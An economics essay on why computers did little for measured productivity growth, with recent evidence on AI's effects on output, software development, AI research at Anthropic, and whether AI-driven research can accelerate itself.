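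The same arithmetic works for recent years. By the BLS figures, capital in private business outside farming grew by 2.6% a year from 2019 to 2024. Software accounted for about 0.9 points of that and information processing equipment for 0.4, so together they made up half of it. If capital earns about 42% of income, as Jones and Tonetti estimate, they added roughly half a point a year to output growth, which was 2.7%. (The equipment category includes telephones, photocopiers and medical devices, so this is a little too high for computers alone.)

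Growth accounting only divides recorded growth among its sources, though, and can't show what would have happened without computers. It assumes that a computer earns the return its owner requires, so it counts a contribution even from a system that nobody uses. If a firm's new system helps its customers for free, any gain in their output is counted in total factor productivity and isn't attributed to computers.

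### Too small to see

The simplest answer to Solow is that in 1987 computers were too small a share of output and of the capital stock to have much effect on productivity. Triplett (1999) lists this explanation first in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*.

I think this explanation is right for 1987. A contribution of a quarter of a point is worth having, but it would have been easy to miss when productivity growth had fallen by more than a point. The explanation shows why computers did not raise growth noticeably, but not why growth slowed.

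Computers were no longer rare after 2004, so rarity cannot explain their limited effect on growth in those years. That effect depends on their share of income, which never became large and, by Jones and Tonetti's figures, has shrunk since the dot-com years.

### Waiting for the factory to be rebuilt

The Stanford economic historian Paul David offered a more hopeful explanation in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which compared computers with electric power. Edison opened his first generating stations in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

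The reason was the design of the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners built these factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

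The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But few owners would pull down a usable factory to do this, so most waited until the old one wore out. Productivity growth in manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the jump to the spread of electric motors.

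Firms that put a computer on each desk but kept passing paper between the desks were in much the same position. David's argument looked strong five years later, when productivity growth picked up. There is evidence that using computers mattered as well as making them. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, located the later slowdown in industries that produce information technology or use it intensively, which suggests that the earlier gains had come in those industries.

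The comparison with electricity is inexact. The productivity revival came 50 years after ENIAC and about 25 after the first microprocessor, so whether the delay was longer or shorter than electricity's depends on which machine one compares to the dynamo. A delay also doesn't explain why the gains ended after nine years.

### Investment that nobody records

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain the delay with a theory of mismeasurement that they call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a new technology has to retrain its staff, redesign its procedures and clean up its data. This work is an investment, like putting up a building, but national accounts mostly leave it out.

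For example, a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise the work, so it sells only 90 units, and its measured productivity falls by 10%. If the reorganisation is worth ten units, the firm is really producing as much as before. Once the reorganisation is finished, all 100 workers make the product again and turn out 108 units. Measured productivity then rises by 20%, from 90 to 108, although the true improvement is 8%. Statisticians understate growth at first and overstate it later, and a graph of the error over time looks like a J.

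In their 2021 article, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that, after allowing for such investment in computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Based on the growth rates in the table, US output per hour in 2017 would have been about 43% higher if it had kept growing at its 1948 to 1973 pace. The hidden investment would fill around two fifths of that gap, which is a large correction, though the comparison is rough because the two figures measure different kinds of productivity.

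The theory also predicts that measured growth should eventually overstate actual growth. If the years before 1995 were the bottom of the J-curve and the revival reflected returns on earlier hidden investment, the theory can explain the second slowdown only by assuming a second, larger round of such investment. That is possible, since firms kept buying software, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

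### Products that cost nothing

Others think the missing gains went to consumers. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, argues that economists should give up their "TFP-fetishism". Statisticians designed gross domestic product, the usual measure of output, for what he calls "a wheat-and-steel economy". Services now make up 70% to 80% of value added, and it is hard to say how much a better diagnosis or an easier purchase adds to output. Mokyr accepts that the figures were always imperfect, but argues that the error has been growing because the statistics leave out more when firms bring out new products faster.

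Measurement error could explain the slowdowns only if it grew after 1973, shrank in the late 1990s, when the Internet was spreading, and grew again after 2004. Mokyr doesn't show that it followed this pattern.

Syverson tested the idea for the later slowdown in a 2017 article. He estimated that if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004, American output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion larger, or some $8,400 for each person. The largest estimate he could find of what people gain from digital products beyond what they pay was less than a third of that. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that used or produced more information technology. (This is consistent with his work on the J-curve, which is about investment inside firms and not about free products.)

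More recent estimates of the consumer's gain are higher. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) examines an argument by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who values the time that people choose to spend online. About 186 million American adults used Facebook for 35 minutes a day in 2020, which comes to $287 billion a year at the minimum wage. For all social media he gets more than $1 trillion. This is still well under half of Syverson's figure, and it is too generous, because only the improvement over what people would otherwise have done is a gain, and most of them would have spent the time on something else they enjoyed, such as television.

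Official price indexes for computers may be wrong, but economists have disagreed about the direction of the error. Triplett discusses the suspicion that the indexes fell too fast, whereas Nordhaus found that prices fell considerably faster than the indexes did.

### Whether the best uses ran out

Robert Gordon, Mokyr's colleague at Northwestern, largely accepts the statistics. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electric light, running water and the car, changed almost everything people did at home and at work, and that this could happen only once. Computers changed a narrower set of activities, mainly entertainment, communication and information processing. Offices switched from paper and filing cabinets to screens and databases, mostly within a decade, and after about 2004 there was much less left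 to switch.

The figures for the following years fit his view well. Gordon and Sayed report that output per hour grew 1.1% a year from 2010 to 2019, the slowest growth of any decade on record.

Coyle and Hampton's result narrows Gordon's claim without refuting it. Computers kept improving after 2004, so profitable new uses for them must have run out, rather than progress in computing itself. A word processor that runs a thousand times faster doesn't produce letters any faster, because the typist's speed is the limit.

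New uses for computers are harder to predict than cheaper chips, so I would put less weight on Gordon's forecast than on his history. Mokyr sees no technological reason for growth in welfare to slow. He also finds the pessimists inconsistent, since they worry both that machines will replace workers and that output per worker won't rise. The pessimists could reply that machines can displace workers in a few industries while productivity barely changes in the rest.

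### Two per cent a year, with or without computers

In 1995 Jones challenged Romer's growth model with evidence that American output per person had grown at close to 2% a year for a century, however much research effort rose. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research grew about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s alone. Against that record the productivity paradox looks less unusual, because computers are one more large effort that failed to raise the growth rate.

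One explanation on Triplett's list fits this record. People judge a technological revolution by the number of new products, but a steady growth rate requires that number to rise in proportion to the number that already exist. An economy with 1,000 products that adds 50 in a year has grown its range by 5%. Once it has 10,000 products, it needs 500 new ones to grow at the same rate. If it adds 200, four times as many as before, the year will feel like a revolution even though the growth rate has dropped to 2%.

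Computers may have kept growth near its old rate as the gains from electricity and the car faded. If they now supply about half a percentage point of growth a year, and nothing else would have replaced them, growth would be about that much lower without them. Growth accounting can't confirm this, because the money spent on computers would have gone into something else. But it would explain how computers could be useful without raising the long-run growth rate, as Jones's model predicts for a technology whose benefits fade.

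### What the revival settled

Productivity growth in the late 1990s showed that computers were useful and that their effects could appear in the statistics, but it did not show that they had raised the long-run growth rate. From 1996 to 2004, output per hour grew by 3.3% a year instead of 1.5%. This left it about 17% higher than it would have been at the slower rate, a gain equal to between ten and eleven years of growth at that rate. If the faster rate had lasted until 2019, output per hour would have been another 30% higher by then.

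The faster productivity growth that began in the mid-1990s did not last. Fernald found that the slowdown began before the 2008 recession, so the recession did not cause it, and that trend growth had returned to about its pace of 1973 to 1995. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) cites official estimates that slower growth of total factor productivity accounts for 60% to 65% of the drop, so most of it did not come from firms cutting back on equipment. This pattern is what we would expect if computers raised the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate.

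Some people took the burst as the start of a lasting acceleration. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the American economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year and that the underlying rate would keep rising. From 2002 to 2024, growth passed 3.5% only in 2004 and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Nobody could have told from the 2001 figures alone that the burst was temporary.

The same uncertainty applies to the faster growth since 2019. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the current trend at 2.5% a year, close to the rate in the boom years. This may be partly due to AI, or to other causes. But the official average since late 2019 is 2.2%, and BLS (2026) calculates the same average since 1947.

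## What AI has done to output and research so far

American productivity figures for 2026 are the natural place to look for an effect of AI on growth. Output per hour in business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to a preliminary estimate that The Tribune reported on 5 November. One quarter is weak evidence, and the same release raised the second-quarter estimate from 1.4% to 2.1%. The 2.1% growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for the year to autumn 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is about the long-run average.

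In the same release, labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, real hourly pay rose 1.0%, about half as fast as output per hour. One would expect labour's share to fall if firms were handing workers' tasks to machines. But Nordhaus found capital's share rising from 2000, long before language models, so AI can't have started the trend, and these totals can't separate AI's effect from other causes.

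Economists have little direct evidence of how much AI has added to output. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) judge that its measured contribution is small compared with what the systems can do. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and others, in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies about 0.6% fewer workers. The expected productivity gain is a little under half a percentage point a year, close to what computers and software already contribute. Executives may be poor forecasters, and firms may be making the unrecorded investments that the J-curve theory describes, but these executives don't expect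 anything like a new growth mode soon.

### What each view leads one to expect

| View | What should be visible by 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI carries existing knowledge, as print did | People find and reuse what others know more quickly, but AI discovers little by itself |
| Unimproved tasks hold back the whole | Large gains in some tasks, and much smaller gains in finished output |
| AI is a normal technology that spreads slowly | Systems improve fast, while most firms change little |
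| AI adds minds to the workforce | Output rises with the number of AI workers, and AI research begins to speed itself up |

The last view is hard to test with national figures, because Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast applies only if AI becomes far more capable than it is today. A better test is whether AI has the same effect as extra workers where people already use it heavily, especially in programming and AI research.

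### Doubling the code at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured this by pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues check before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the paper treats its results as an upper bound for the industry.

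The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. How much of this AI caused depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Rise in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, with no adjustment | 109% |
| Each developer before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes common to everyone in a month | 46% |
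| Adopters against colleagues who had not yet adopted, by two methods | 14% and 18% |

He and colleagues prefer the 46% estimate. The two lowest estimates are not significant at the 5% level, but both average over early and late months of use, and the gain grew as developers kept using the tools. It was about 12% when a developer started and close to a doubling after nine months. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so part of this may reflect differences in how keen they were.

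There is decent evidence that the gain was real, although managers' targets often change what people count instead of what they do. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and only about 12% in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. This goes well beyond a faster way of looking things up, and on the view that AI adds minds, one would expect output to rise roughly in line with the amount of AI labour. It rose far less. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one of the two main tools went from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. On those figures, each doubling of spending went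 with about 13% more pull requests. (Other things changed in those months too, including the models, so this is a rough guide.)

Colleagues still had to check the work. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the number per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The company made up the difference with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

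The company partly automated this bottleneck away. Developers reversed accepted changes no more often than before, so there was no sudden drop in quality, though that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. If machine review turns out to be good enough, the next human task becomes the limit, which is how growth continues in Jones and Tonetti's model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also reported that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

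### From code to software that people use

A pull request is still far from a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what happens at later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same week were probably using it privately.

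They distinguish tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Together, these had the following effects:

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
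| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

AI's effect shrinks at each step towards the customer. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one step and human effort at the next, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed between tasks.

The formula for a gain in information tasks gives a simplified version of their model. If writing code makes up half the cost of a release and the elasticity is 0.25, making coding 2.8 times as productive raises finished output by 24%. Making it infinitely productive raises output by only 26%.

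Customers gained even less. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in Apple's and Google's app stores, Google's store for its Chrome browser, and SourceForge, a site for free software. New applications increased sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, mildly in Google's app store, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them had almost no users. The extra applications may be poor, or people may take time to discover good ones. The data are not enough to determine which, and they exclude software that firms write for themselves.

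Even a generous estimate of the effect on the economy is small. If every developer released 30% more software of the same value, and software is about 2% of American output, as Jones and Tonetti say, output would be about 0.6% larger. Over the four years since the first of these tools appeared, that would add about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth.

The gain may also be much smaller across all developers than among those who adopted the tools. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this had increased code contributions by only 3.6%. The paper appeared in January 2026, before most of the recent rise in agent use, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

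This evidence best fits the bottleneck view. Some of it also fits the idea that AI is a normal technology, since one unusually willing company needed ten months to reach its target and old code hardly benefited.

### AI research at Anthropic

Extra minds should matter first in AI research, because the people who build the models also use them most. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

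By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

Anthropic compiled these figures from internal records such as workplace chat messages on Slack. The company has an interest in the results, and nobody outside it has reproduced them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge work done by AI.

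The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. Anthropic was much more restrained about speed in its July 2026 assessment of a new model, Claude Opus 5. It said the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

The two statements are compatible. Suppose Claude did 26% of the research without taking any human time, and people spent all their time on the other 74%. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, research would go about 83% faster at an elasticity of 0.5. At the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found in software, the same reasoning gives about 49%. The actual gain from that 26% should be smaller because people still supervise the work Claude leads, but Claude's help with the rest would add something.

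### Agents with an open question

Most tests of AI on research use tasks that a computer can score, such as training a small model faster, and AI agents now do well on them. In AlphaEvolve, a system from 2025, a language model proposed programs and a computer scored each one. Its makers reported improvements on mathematical as well as computing problems. The automatic score verifies that a program does better on the chosen measure, but someone had to choose a measure worth improving.

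Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on questions with no such score. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so that the agent could not look up the answers. They gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for computing, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

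The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the researchers had taken, but the human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents failed mostly through poor judgment. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. When AI reviewers criticised the work, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. They stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

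Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have favoured their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, helped run the study. But when a rival system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted one of the questions, it repeated nearly every failure, and Kirgis and colleagues published much of the material so that others could judge it.

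AI has done better in blind review. One AI-written paper passed review for a conference workshop, and another was accepted to the main programme of a language research conference after people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give these results little weight because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

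Neither side of the argument about minds fully explains these results. An agent that does a week of engineering unaided does more than transmit other people's knowledge, but agents have made discoveries mainly where a machine could check which attempts had worked. People who divide the growth of knowledge into creation, transmission and selection would say that agents are becoming good at producing variations but are still poor at selecting among them. Making variations easier to produce helps most in fields where they are also easy to check.

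### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

If AI speeds up AI research, better models produce still better ones, much as more people once produced more ideas that fed more people. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to accelerate without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing. They multiply three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** This is how much AI algorithms eventually improve for each 1% of extra research effort. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computing. Both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year, so they put the return at 1.
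2. **The effect of better algorithms on ability.** They measure ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their scale this quantity is about 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. **The effect of ability on research effort.** This is how much more research gets done when the models gain one point.

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, which requires each point to add at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which gives a product of about 0.56.

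At that strength, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 5.6%, then about 3.2%, and so on, adding up to about 23%. The loop speeds up progress but fades unless people keep adding researchers and chips. Jones's account of ordinary research is similar, but with a weaker boost.

The fourfold estimate is a self-report, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. The gain in engineers' productivity also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research needs computing for experiments as well as people. By one estimate, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

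The other inputs are nearly as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress in algorithms that run up to tenfold. Putting that figure into their formula changes the answer:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Strength of the loop if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | If twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The estimate of 1.18 is probably too high, because research effort has also grown faster recently, which lowers the return to research. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues treat their conclusion as tentative, and a plausible change to one input can reverse it. They expect the loop to strengthen, because each generation of models has helped researchers more than the last.

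They also doubt that a loop above 1 would show up in the economy immediately. AI might accelerate only at narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming, parts of mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. Messier work might need data that better algorithms can't supply. The acceleration could also stop if AI improves only some of the procedures that training needs, or if a procedure nears its maximum efficiency, since one already at 50% can at most double.

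In a slower feedback loop, better models earn more and firms use the income to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already running inside AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year, though investors still fund most of their spending. Its strength in the whole economy depends on how much a better model adds to output. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on this, and nine in ten of the surveyed executives reported no effect so far.
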